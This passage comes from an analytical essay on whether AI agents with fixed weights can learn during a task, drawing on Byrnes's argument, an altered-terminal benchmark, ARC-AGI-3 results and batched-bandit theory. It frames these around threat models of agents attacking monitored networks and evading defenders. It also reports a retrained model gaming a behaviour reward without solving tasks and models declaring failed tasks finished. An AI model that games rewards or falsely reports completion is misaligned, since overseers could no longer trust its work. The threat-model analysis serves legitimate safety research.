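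4. If the field's concepts are not in the weights, every pass has to construct them from the text in the context. For a tall enough stack of concepts, the layers run out.
5. Anything the model writes down becomes more text in the context, and the next pass has to make sense of it with the same weights.

Byrnes concludes that a model can use a concept fluently only if the concept is already in its weights. He grants that a model may imitate a few steps of real learning in its context, perhaps as much as a person could do in a minute. He also grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could copy any learner. But he claims that practical networks can't reproduce millions of weight changes, each building on the last, without changing their own weights. He doesn't conclude that language models are unintelligent or could never lead to superintelligence.

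Byrnes illustrates the claim with a thought experiment in which someone trains a language model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly, or develop the subject further. A person who had never seen the subject could do so after some weeks or months with the same books.

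Byrnes says his prediction fits two facts about existing models: companies spend billions of dollars on training data, and models struggle with unusual private software whose parts fit together in ways not found on the internet. The spending is weak evidence, because good training data would be valuable under almost any theory of how models work. The trouble with private software is more relevant, but such software is also long, poorly documented and hard for new employees to understand.

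The 2016 experiments qualify Byrnes's claim but don't refute it. Duan and colleagues' copy of the Gittins player learned as well as the original. One reader of Byrnes's post trained a small network to imitate another lever strategy for 50 pulls and reported that it kept learning up to the hundredth. But a lever player only has to estimate payoffs, since it already has the concept of a lever that pays at a certain rate.

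Byrnes is much harsher about a group of papers that claim to train transformers (the type of network behind language models) to imitate a reinforcement learning agent as it improves. He says that they confuse learning a good strategy from this teacher with learning how to learn. To test for the difference, he proposes stopping the teacher's training before it has mastered the game and seeing whether the imitator discovers strategies that the teacher never used. A commenter offered a graph from one paper as an example of such discovery, then agreed that he had misread it. This criticism doesn't apply to AdA, which learned from rewards as well as from a teacher agent and found solutions to new tasks on its own. In the discussion, however, Byrnes extends his claim to systems trained by reinforcement learning, and AdA's success with simple puzzles doesn't settle whether that broader claim is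 right.

### Can written notes and stored activations fill the gap?

One reply is that a model's own writing removes the limit on successive steps. Each pass adds a token to the context, and the next pass uses the extended context. A model with 60 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore take up to 600,000 successive steps. But each written token carries little information to the next pass. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it carries less than 17 bits, while the pass that produced it computed many thousands of numbers.

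Byrnes answers that the model's notes are an extension of the textbook. The books already contain good explanations of matrices, and if the model can't understand those in one pass, it won't understand its own notes either. The commenter who made the point replied that a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own lower layers, try many versions, and notice when one wasn't working, and that reinforcement learning could reward all of this. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, and later thought it somewhat less likely that text of this kind exists.

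Byrnes's argument is most open to doubt here. Step 5 shows that a note has to be usable within one pass, but it doesn't rule out useful notes of that kind. Mathematicians routinely apply a short result without repeating the long derivation behind it. Similarly, a model might slowly work out a procedure for solving a type of problem, write it down, and follow it afterward. Byrnes accepts that a model could in theory carry out any computation by rote in this way, but he thinks it unrealistic and doesn't regard it as understanding. A procedure that works may still be enough for someone who only needs the task done.

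At every layer, a transformer stores intermediate results, called activations, for each token and uses them to process later tokens. In another reply, a commenter argued that changing these activations can have the same effect on the next token as changing the weights. If an early passage has led the model to a good internal representation of a matrix, the model can use it in later passages without rebuilding it.

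Byrnes replied that this reuse runs only from lower layers to higher ones. A token at layer 4 can use what earlier tokens computed at lower layers, but not what they computed at layer 7. An insight that forms near the top of the network can get back to the bottom only as a written token. The commenter agreed but still thought the written tokens might be enough, though they doubted that ordinary training builds the necessary mechanisms.

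Recurrent networks don't have this restriction, because their internal state passes from one step to the next without a limit on successive computations. Another participant asked whether a similar connection in a transformer, from its last layer back to its first, would answer the objection. Byrnes said that a recurrent network's state of a billion numbers could in principle stand in for another learner's changing weights, but he doesn't believe training would ever find such a solution in practice. The evidence from small systems is mixed. The networks Wang and colleagues used for levers had only 48 units. In AdA's world, plain recurrent networks performed much worse than transformers, so access to memory seems to have mattered more there than the number of successive steps.

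The commenter argued that most tasks don't need a new field of concepts, which is the reply most relevant to dangerous activities. Even automating AI research might not need one, because statistics, computer science and machine learning already supply the ideas and much easy work remains. Byrnes takes a similar view of programming tasks that take a person eight hours. He says someone who had read two billion lines of code could do them without learning anything new, by combining known ideas in new ways. He compares this to picturing a pink fuzzy microphone falling from a helicopter into a stadium full of bunnies, which nobody has seen but which takes no new concepts to imagine.

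Byrnes, like Dupoux and colleagues, does not call this learning. But his position is consistent with an agent completing a day's skilled work in a program it has never seen, without ever acquiring a new concept.

### How to test the claim

The linear algebra experiment could settle much of this, but it would need careful controls. A laboratory would train one model without linear algebra and an otherwise identical model with it. It would then give the first model the textbooks, plenty of room to write, and questions that require more and more new concepts that build on one another. It would also update the weights of a copy of the first model by training it on the textbooks and many worked problems.

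If the model with only the textbooks failed as the stacks grew taller while the retrained copy succeeded, the result would strongly support Byrnes. If longer written reasoning let the first model match the retrained copy, the replies would be right. If both failed, we would learn little from the experiment, because the model might be too weak or the training material too limited.

Byrnes said in the discussion that nobody had done the experiment, and nobody appears to have published a result since. It would be expensive, because a model has to be large to learn well from its context. Removing linear algebra from the training data would also be difficult, because it is used throughout physics, statistics, computer graphics and machine learning, and a thorough filter would remove much other technical knowledge. A cheaper version could use an invented subject with its own definitions and theorems,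 but if a model mastered it, a skeptic could say it only rearranged familiar ideas.

### Recombining concepts and forming new ones

An agent can learn during a task by recombining concepts it already has or by forming new ones. The lever player, the maze agent and AdA all recombined existing concepts, and tests on current agents can measure how well language models do this. Byrnes's argument is mainly about forming new concepts. If he is right, premise 3 is true of tasks that require new concepts, but it may still be false of tasks that require only new combinations of existing ones.

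The line between the two is less clear for the unfamiliar industrial control system from the previous section. The agent's weights probably contain the concepts of pumps, valves, pressure limits and network messages. They don't contain the fact that message 17 closes the third valve in this plant, but the agent could find that out by sending the message and watching the pressure, much as AdA discovers which objects combine. Learning a hundred such facts separately would mostly require memory. If the effect of each message depended on several others, in a pattern unlike anything in its training, the agent would be in a situation more like that of the model with the linear algebra textbooks.

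## Tests of how well agents handle surprises

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how much agents with fixed weights learn during a task. Singh and colleagues took command-line tasks that agents could already do and changed one thing in the environment without telling the agent. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in a small video game with no instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

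### Breaking one assumption

A random change to a computer makes a poor test, because the agent may never run into it, or it may make the task impossible. To avoid both problems, Singh and colleagues built a pipeline called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), which starts from successful runs and looks for the assumptions behind them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does most of the work:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times. If every attempt fails, the pipeline drops the task.
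2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists what they relied on that the instructions never promised, such as a writable directory or a particular version of a program.
3. It designs a change that makes one of these assumptions false and writes a new solution for the altered environment. The instructions and the standard for success stay the same.
4. The pipeline checks that the new solution works, that the original one no longer does, and that at least one of eight fresh attempts by GPT-5.5 succeeds.
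5. GPT-5.5 reads the fresh attempts. The pipeline discards the altered task if any attempt succeeded without adapting to the change or tried to cheat the test.

In one task, the agent has to start a server that keeps running in the background. Agents usually do this with the standard command nohup. The altered environment puts a script in front of nohup that refuses to launch the server, but the agent can still launch it without nohup. In one run, the small model GPT-5.4-mini read the launch log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server directly. In another run, the same model kept trying commands that used nohup and never got the server working.

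Other changes produce no error message. In one task, an agent has to count the lines containing the word "ERROR" in some log files, but the altered files store text in an unusual encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing. One run of GPT-5.5 treated the zeros as suspicious, repeated the search, got zeros again and reported them. A run of GPT-5.4-mini examined the raw bytes, recognized the encoding and got the right counts.

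The adaptation gap is the difference between an agent's success rates in the two versions of a task:

Δ = P(familiar) − P(altered)

AGNI keeps only changes that defeat the original solution, so the gap measures how well agents cope with them, not how often such changes occur. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes at least four out of five for how plausibly they could arise in practice, but nobody compared these ratings with records of real failures.

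### How much success the changes cost

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of familiar and altered tasks from three collections. Each model made five attempts at each version, with at most 32 turns per attempt. On the Endless Terminals collection, the average success rate was 84.1% for the familiar versions but only 53.4% for the altered ones. TB-Lite showed a similar drop (63.6% against 37.6%), and Terminal-Bench 2 a smaller one (56.2% against 39.8%). The table gives the results for Endless Terminals. Its fourth column shows the success rate on altered tasks divided by the rate on familiar ones, and its last column shows the share of altered runs in which the model repeated a failed approach at least once.

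| Model | Familiar | Altered | Share of success kept | Runs with a repeated failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 77% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 66% | 15.2% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 81% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 83% | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 37% | 27.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 49% | 40.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 37% | 28.1% |

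A model's performance on a familiar task does not reliably predict how well it adapts. GPT-5.4-mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash in the familiar environments but twelve points lower in the altered ones. The changes were based on GPT-5.5's strategies, so they might have been irrelevant to other models, but every model ran into the altered component in more than 90% of its runs.

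The size of the gap can mislead because a model that rarely succeeds can't drop by many points. On Terminal-Bench 2, the gap was 14.3 points for Mistral Large 3 and 9.1 for GPT-5.5, but Mistral lost two-thirds of its successes (from 21.1% to 6.9%) while GPT-5.5 lost a tenth (from 88.8% to 79.7%). GPT-5.5 also has an advantage throughout, because the pipeline discarded every altered task that GPT-5.5 couldn't solve in eight tries.

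More reasoning between commands usually helped. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success in the altered environments from 41.5% to 61.9% and shrank its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi 2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high. Developers can therefore improve within-task learning in some models without changing the weights, by letting the model reason more before it acts.

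### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

Singh and colleagues reran the altered tasks with instructions that stated the change but gave no advice, to separate the difficulty of discovering a change from that of dealing with it. On Endless Terminals, this recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost success (59.2% to 82.1% across models), or about 22 of the 31 points a typical model lost. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing what had changed, and a warning from another copy of the agent might have prevented it.

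However, the agents had usually seen some sign of the change. GPT-5.5 recognized that something was wrong in 80.6% of its runs and Grok 4.20 in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and found a way around it in 77.5%, while Grok diagnosed it in only 55.3% and found a way around it in only 47.1%. Some of this difference may come from the settings, because GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok ran without reasoning. But DeepSeek V4 Flash also ran without reasoning, yet kept a larger share of its success than any other model in the table.

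Agents succeeded more often when they diagnosed the problem before changing strategy. Grok completed the task 64% of the time when it did so, compared with 20% when it changed strategy without a diagnosis. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. This doesn't prove that diagnosis caused the success, since a problem that is easy to diagnose may also be easy to fix. GPT-5.5 also assigned all these labels, including those for its own runs.

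Models that adapted poorly also gave up early more often. Mistral Large 3 declared the task finished immediately after a failed or partly failed step in 31% of its runs, compared with 14% for GPT-5.5. The three models that adapted best took an average of 1.4 to 2.2 more turns in the altered environments than in the familiar ones. If a turn takes about ten seconds, the changes delayed them by less than half a minute on average.

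Singh and colleagues warn that their tests cover a limited kind of adaptation and don't show how agents would handle several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended use. They also warn that using a language model to help build and judge the tasks may have introduced biases that their checks missed. The models tested are also becoming outdated. The study's version of GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, more than four months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

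### Training a model to expect surprises

In the same paper, Singh and colleagues test the next-model reading of premise 4, the claim that retraining can't make a later model better at learning during a task. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model with eight billion parameters, on 8,000 tasks in unaltered environments using GRPO. In this reinforcement learning method, the model attempts each task several times, and the update favors the attempts that did better than the rest. They then trained new copies of the model on sets of the same size in which half the environments were altered. None of the training sets included the test tasks.

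| Training | Familiar | Altered | Gap (points) | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, unaltered environments | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, unaltered environments | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half altered (different tasks) | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, half altered (same tasks in both versions) | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
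| The same, with a label for each command's purpose | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary GRPO training widened the gap from 29.2 to 45.8 points because the model got better at the tasks. The share of its success that survived a change stayed at about 20%, so it had become neither more rigid nor better at handling surprises. Training on altered environments reduced the gap to 28.6 points and raised success under novelty from 11.1% to 27.6%, with almost no loss in the familiar environments.

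ECHO adds a second training task to GRPO, in which the model learns to predict what the terminal will print. The ECHO model scored 26.3% in altered environments without having trained on any, nearly as much as the model that had trained on thousands of them. Knowing better how a computer normally responds may make it easier for a model to recognize and explain an abnormal response. If so, developers could improve adaptation without training for it directly.

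In the last row of the table, the model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying before writing it. Adding these instructions to an already trained model raised its success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, and training with them from the start raised it to 37.9%. Rewarding particular behaviors worked less well. With one reward for trying new fixes after a failure, the model diagnosed or revised soon after a failure 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%. But its commands also failed more than twice as often, and its success on altered tasks dropped to 25.1%. The model learned to produce the rewarded pattern of commands without getting better at solving the problem.

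This is good evidence against the next-model reading, at least in a familiar kind of environment. No model could have learned the particular change in a test task from its training, yet the retrained models were much better at discovering it. The improvement may be narrow, since AGNI produced the changes in both the training and the test tasks. On the separate TB-Lite collection, training on paired environments raised success under novelty only from 2.7% to 5.0%. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, improved from 2.9% to 5.5%. Nobody knows how much the same training would improve a frontier model.

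### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 removes most of the familiarity that a language model has with a terminal, even one where a command doesn't work as expected. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, describes the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game is shown on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, and the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The grid never shows words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who passed the first level by luck will probably get stuck.

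Of the 135 games, 110 are private. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of the ten could finish without preparation. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least one person solved each game, not that a typical person solved them all.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the median person who completed a level took *h* actions and the AI took *a*, the AI's score for the level is

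(*h* / *a*)²

with a small bonus for beating the human figure and zero for a level it doesn't complete. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. To limit costs, the foundation stops an AI once it has used five times the human number. Thinking is free, since only actions that affect the game count. Later levels carry more weight: in a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last one-third.

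This rule makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that finished only the first level of a five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7% for that game. If it did this in one of 13 games and scored zero in the other 12, its overall score would be about 0.5%.

That is roughly where the best models stood at first. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37% at launch, under an earlier version of the rule that used the second-best human player as the standard. A little later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, though the same model succeeded in about three-quarters of its runs in altered terminals. Within-task learning evidently isn't one general capacity that a single test could measure.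 *ARC-AGI-3* suggests this is because models reason well only in domains where they already have a lot of knowledge.

Scores then rose quickly. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, up from the previous record of 7.8% set by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a different harness.

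Astra also learned efficiently. With the second harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a frontier model has worked out the rules, it usually acts about as efficiently as a person. It had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could finish the games. Astra recorded what it had learned in a compact notation it invented for each game, with symbols for the position of objects, the effect of each control and the order of the next moves. It cost about $340 per game, compared with less than $13 (before bonuses) for a human tester.

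### What the harness keeps

Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible reply. The other harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
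|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score depends heavily on how much the model reasons with the standard harness, but hardly at all with the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests why. In the foundation's earlier tests, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to interpret the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

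Preserved reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Astra scored 61 points higher with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", when it should have had little private reasoning to preserve. Keeping more of the conversation may have helped. The foundation hasn't published a test that changes one feature at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

Companies benefit from using the harness that makes their model look best. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure comes from the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. Chollet accepted general settings available to every customer, but rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

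An experiment in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper supports this distinction. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game when it used a harness that researchers at Duke University had designed around a few public games, and 0% without the harness. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness contained some of its designers' understanding of how to play, which didn't help in a game they hadn't anticipated. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a perfect score on the public games for an agent called Tycho, but this is weak evidence that Tycho handles surprises well, because anyone can study those games in advance. Its developers also reported the score themselves.

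The adapter's result is more relevant to premise 3, because the premise concerns agents with fixed weights, and an operator who wants an agent to succeed at something dangerous will choose a harness that preserves what it has learned. OpenAI already uses both settings in its products. Much of the reason for GPT-5.6 Sol's poor scores was that the software kept discarding what the model had learned, though the scores looked like evidence that it couldn't learn.

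### Familiar puzzles in a new form

The rapid rise may also have happened because developers trained their models for this kind of game. ARC-AGI-3's format became public in March, before Anthropic had finished Claude Opus 5. The foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks. It found Google's Gemini 3 using the benchmark's code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

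Tests on a private set of puzzle games called Witness give some support to this suspicion. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common elements before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says one would expect this pattern from training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

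A model that knows the rules before it moves hasn't learned them during the task. In that case, premise 1 of the skeptical argument is false, because training had covered the environment. Prior knowledge of the rules can't fully explain Astra's results, though, because the private games share few rules with the public ones, and players can't complete later levels without finding out how the particular game works. Training on many similar games would more plausibly have helped Astra learn such games faster, just as practice on thousands of pairs of levers produced a network that could learn a new pair. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about half a year would then be further evidence against the next-model reading, but it would show improvement within one family of puzzles.

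### Long contexts and long tasks

OpenAI says that a fuller context can slightly impair a model's performance, which is one reason it prefers summaries to keeping everything in the context. The effect can be much larger when a task depends on many details at once. The GraphWalks test fills the context with a description of a large network, and the model has to follow the network's links. For contexts of 256,000 to one million tokens, ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも* gives scores of 84.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 71.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

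Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* gives much higher scores on the same test (99.7%, 98.7% and 90.6%) but doesn't state the context length. If these come from shorter contexts, as seems likely, Astra loses 27 points as the context grows and Argon loses 15. The figures for the longest contexts come from Google and favor its own model. GraphWalks measures whether a model can use what is in its context, not whether it can learn from experience. Still, an agent that has tried 2,000 commands on an unfamiliar network needs to connect the results of command 40 with those of command 1,900, and these scores suggest that it will sometimes fail.

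Summaries avoid the long context but may omit a detail that matters later, as happened to Patel's coding agent. An agent on a long task has to choose between these two kinds of loss, and neither benchmark tests that choice on tasks that last days. Singh and colleagues allow 32 turns, and the ARC-AGI-3 games were meant to take a person about 20 minutes.

According to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games, and his colleagues argue that the real obstacle is longer learning, because language models lack the mechanisms to build up and refine knowledge over extended play. They propose that a general game player should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours. Astra accumulated knowledge over hundreds of moves in games it had never seen, which contradicts the strongest form of their claim about language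 models, but its results don't show whether it could do so for 50 hours.

Some longer games offer weak evidence that models can adapt. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed and beaten a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the end of its training data. But the model may have learned useful strategies in training, because the internet is full of advice about Pokémon and Slay the Spire 2 is the sequel to a popular game. A better test would give agents a week-long task with several hidden changes, some of which contradict what the agent learned earlier in the task. It would also need an equally long version without changes, so that researchers could tell whether an agent had failed to adapt or had lost track of its work.

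### How much of premise 3 survives

Premise 3 is false as a claim about all agents with fixed weights. Astra learned the rules and goals of dozens of private games in fewer actions than most of the human players who succeeded, and several older models worked around most of the broken assumptions in their terminals.

The benchmarks don't test Byrnes's argument about new concepts. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately uses only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, that things fall and that some objects pursue goals. Working out which familiar idea applies to a blue square is a good test of recombination, but it gives little evidence about whether an agent could develop the equivalent of linear algebra in its context.

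Reliability is a separate weakness. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5 failed 3.0% of the time in familiar environments and 25.5% in altered ones, so a single relevant surprise made failure more than eight times as likely. If a task contained three such surprises, independent of each other, and GPT-5.5 handled each as well as it handled one, it would succeed about 41% of the time. This is a crude estimate, since later surprises may be easier or harder. Those odds might be acceptable to an attacker who can try many targets, but might not be to someone with only one chance.

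Both benchmarks also give agents more help than many real environments would. A game in ARC-AGI-3 follows fixed rules, waits while the player thinks and moves to the next level when the player wins. Astra could press a key just to see what it did, though this slightly lowered its score, and an agent in a terminal can usually try another command after one fails. On a monitored network, a failed login may alert a defender, who can then change the passwords. The agent would have to learn from fewer experiments, and some of what it had learned would no longer be true.

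## When a slow update is soon enough

An agent that can't experiment freely on a monitored network may not need to if its developer trained it on an earlier version's failure against similar defenses. It then starts the task knowing what the earlier version learned too late to use. Such lessons (*r* in the earlier inequality) can make up for weak learning during the task, but only under certain conditions.

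### Four conditions

Retraining can replace within-task learning when all of these hold:

1. The situation recurs, so a lesson from one task can help with a later one.
2. The situation changes slowly compared with the retraining delay.
3. Lessons carry over from one target to another.
4. Usable training data exists.

Suppose in January an agent fails to break into a company because a new version of a common program rejects the agent's usual commands. Another agent finds commands that work, and a model trained on both attempts comes out in June. The lesson is useful if agents still run into the program in June, if its maker hasn't changed it again, if the same commands work at other companies, and if somebody recorded which commands worked.

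Whether a lesson carries over depends partly on how general it is. For example, language models have already learned that people use their pets' names as passwords, which is useful almost everywhere, but the fact that one administrator uses her dog's name is useless at the next company.

The need for data makes it especially hard to retrain a model to get better at a crime. Attackers have reasons to hide their work from the developer, and a developer that notices an attack will probably use the record to teach the model to refuse. An attacker could retrain an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, himself, but he would have far fewer records to train on than a company with millions of users.

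### How long a lesson stays current

Suppose that conditions change every *P* days and that a model suited to the new conditions arrives *L* days after each change. The model in use is then out of date for the first *L* days of each period and up to date for the rest. The share of time it is up to date is

*f* = max(0, 1 − *L*/*P*)

If an agent succeeds with probability *a* when its model is up to date and *b* when it isn't, its expected success is

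*f* · *a* + (1 − *f*) · *b*

The table uses invented values of *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3.

| Days between changes (*P*) | Retraining delay in days (*L*) | Share of time up to date (*f*) | Expected success | Expected success if changes come at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 60 | 67% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 60 | 60 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 60 | 7 | 88% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In the second row, each new model arrives on the day its lessons go out of date, so retraining adds nothing. Cutting the delay to a week recovers most of the loss. The rough estimate given earlier was that a lesson takes 132 to 230 days to reach a new frontier model. If *L* is in that range, conditions would have to last about 9 to 15 months for the model to be up to date half the time. If *L* is five hours, Cursor's best case, they would have to last only ten hours.

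An agent that learns better during the task has a higher *b*, which helps most when the model is rarely up to date. Raising *b* from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.20 to expected success in the second row but only 0.07 in the first, where the model is usually up to date.

These figures assume that tasks arrive evenly over time, each change makes the old lesson worthless, old conditions never return, and the new model learns the new lesson completely. The formula for *f* also assumes that changes come at regular intervals. If they come at random, with *P* days between them on average, *f* is e^(−*L*/*P*), which gives the last column. The difference is large only when *L* is close to *P*, because some random periods last much longer than average and a late model is still useful in those.

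The calculation also assumes that lessons carry over to every target. If they carry over to only a fraction *c* of targets, *c* · *f* replaces *f*. If *c* is 0.5, expected success in the first row falls from 0.63 to 0.47.

For a target that agents meet only once, *f* is zero, because nobody could have collected the lesson beforehand and there is no later task to use it in. The agent's chance of success is then *b*, which may still be high because a unique target usually has many ordinary parts.

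### Ten junctions

Reacting to results helps an agent much more on some tasks than on others. Optimization theorists measure this benefit by the adaptivity gap, which compares the best plan that reacts to results with the best plan fixed in advance, usually as a ratio. Unlike the adaptation gap that Singh and colleagues measured, it describes the problem rather than the agent.

A path has ten junctions, each with a left and a right turn, and only one of the 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible sequences of turns leads to the goal. An agent that picks a sequence in advance and follows it blindly has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the goal. An agent that notices each wrong turn immediately and can step back always reaches it, so the adaptivity gap is 1,024. This second agent needs five corrections on average and ten at most.

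If a single wrong turn ends the attempt, learning within the task gives the agent no advantage, because it has no chance to use what it learned from the mistake. Its chance of success is again one in 1,024. Most real tasks fall in between. An agent that could make up to three wrong turns before a guard stopped it would succeed 17% of the time, and one that could make up to five would succeed 62% of the time.

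If the path never changes, retraining solves the problem. A developer with a record of one successful trip can train the next model to walk to the goal without reacting to anything. Retraining works even if every wrong turn is fatal, as long as somebody can see where each attempt ended. Each failure then reveals the right choice at one more junction, so ten failures are enough to map the whole path. The skeptical argument therefore fails at premise 4, because retraining is very effective for a stable task in which every mistake is fatal, while within-task learning is nearly useless.

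If the path changes on every attempt, no record of earlier trips contains the route. Retraining could still teach the agent to check for wrong turns and backtrack, the kind of improvement Singh and colleagues found.

### How few updates are enough

A developer that updates a model a few times a year learns in large batches. Mathematicians have studied how much this hurts performance, using the lever machines from an earlier section. They call these machines bandits, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for slot machines. In a batched bandit problem, the player sees results and can change strategy only at the end of each batch.

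Clinical trials work this way, and they were the main motivation for Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*. Their method compares two treatments as follows:

1. In the first batch, half the patients get each treatment.
2. At the end of the batch, a statistical test checks whether one treatment is clearly better. If so, every later patient gets it.
3. If not, the next batch is again split in half.
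4. In the last batch, everyone gets whichever treatment has the better average so far, because there is no later batch in which to use further evidence.

The measure of cost is regret, the difference between the reward the player would have earned by always choosing the best option and the reward the player actually earned. For *T* trials in *M* batches, Perchet and colleagues showed that the lowest regret anyone can guarantee is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

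*T* ^ (1 / (2 − 2^(1−*M*)))

The table gives the value of this expression for a million trials. These values leave out the constants, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

| Batches | Power of *T* | Worst-case regret for *T* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| One for every trial | 1/2 | 1,000 |

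With one batch, the player can't learn anything in time to use it. The first update removes most of the loss, and by the fifth there is little left to gain. The number of batches needed grows very slowly with the number of trials, *T*. It is roughly log₂(ln *T*), which is 3.8 for a million trials and 4.4 for a billion.

The batches have to be the right size, however. With four batches and a million trials, the best times to look at the results are after about 1,600, 63,000 and 400,000 trials. An early look is important because one option may be much worse than the other, and each trial of it would then lose a lot compared with the better one. If the first look finds no clear winner, the options must be fairly similar, so the player can wait longer before the next. With four equal batches, the first look would come after 250,000 trials, half of them on the worse option.

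If people use a developer's models at a steady rate, releasing them on a regular calendar produces nearly equal batches, which are a poor arrangement by this standard. Following the mathematics would mean updating very soon after release, then less often.

In simulations with 10,000 to 40,000 trials and rewards that followed a bell curve, five well-chosen batches had lower regret than UCB2, a standard method that used about 50 batches. UCB2 did better in most other comparisons, but its frequent updates would be impractical in medicine. Perchet and colleagues describe a study that has to wait six months for each patient's result. With their batch sizes the study would take a year and a half, whereas with UCB2 it could need 56 batches and take 28 years.

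*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern with more than two options. Its method drops the clearly worse options at the end of each batch. In a test with 50,000 trials and three options, one with an average reward of 0.6 and the others 0.5, the method with four batches did almost as well as one that updated after every trial. Gao and colleagues also proved that choosing batch sizes in response to earlier results hardly improves the worst case. More updates do help when the best option is better than the others by a known minimum amount. The number of batches needed to match constant updating then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of trials, which is still small.

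These results suggest that a learner can update infrequently and still learn quickly. But they apply to a setting that is ideal for retraining, where the odds never change, every trial is on the same machine, and no mistake is fatal. The player also has thousands of trials to learn from, and regret adds up over all of them. An attacker's single failed attempt on a unique target would barely change that total, even though it is the only result the attacker cares about.

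### Results that arrive late

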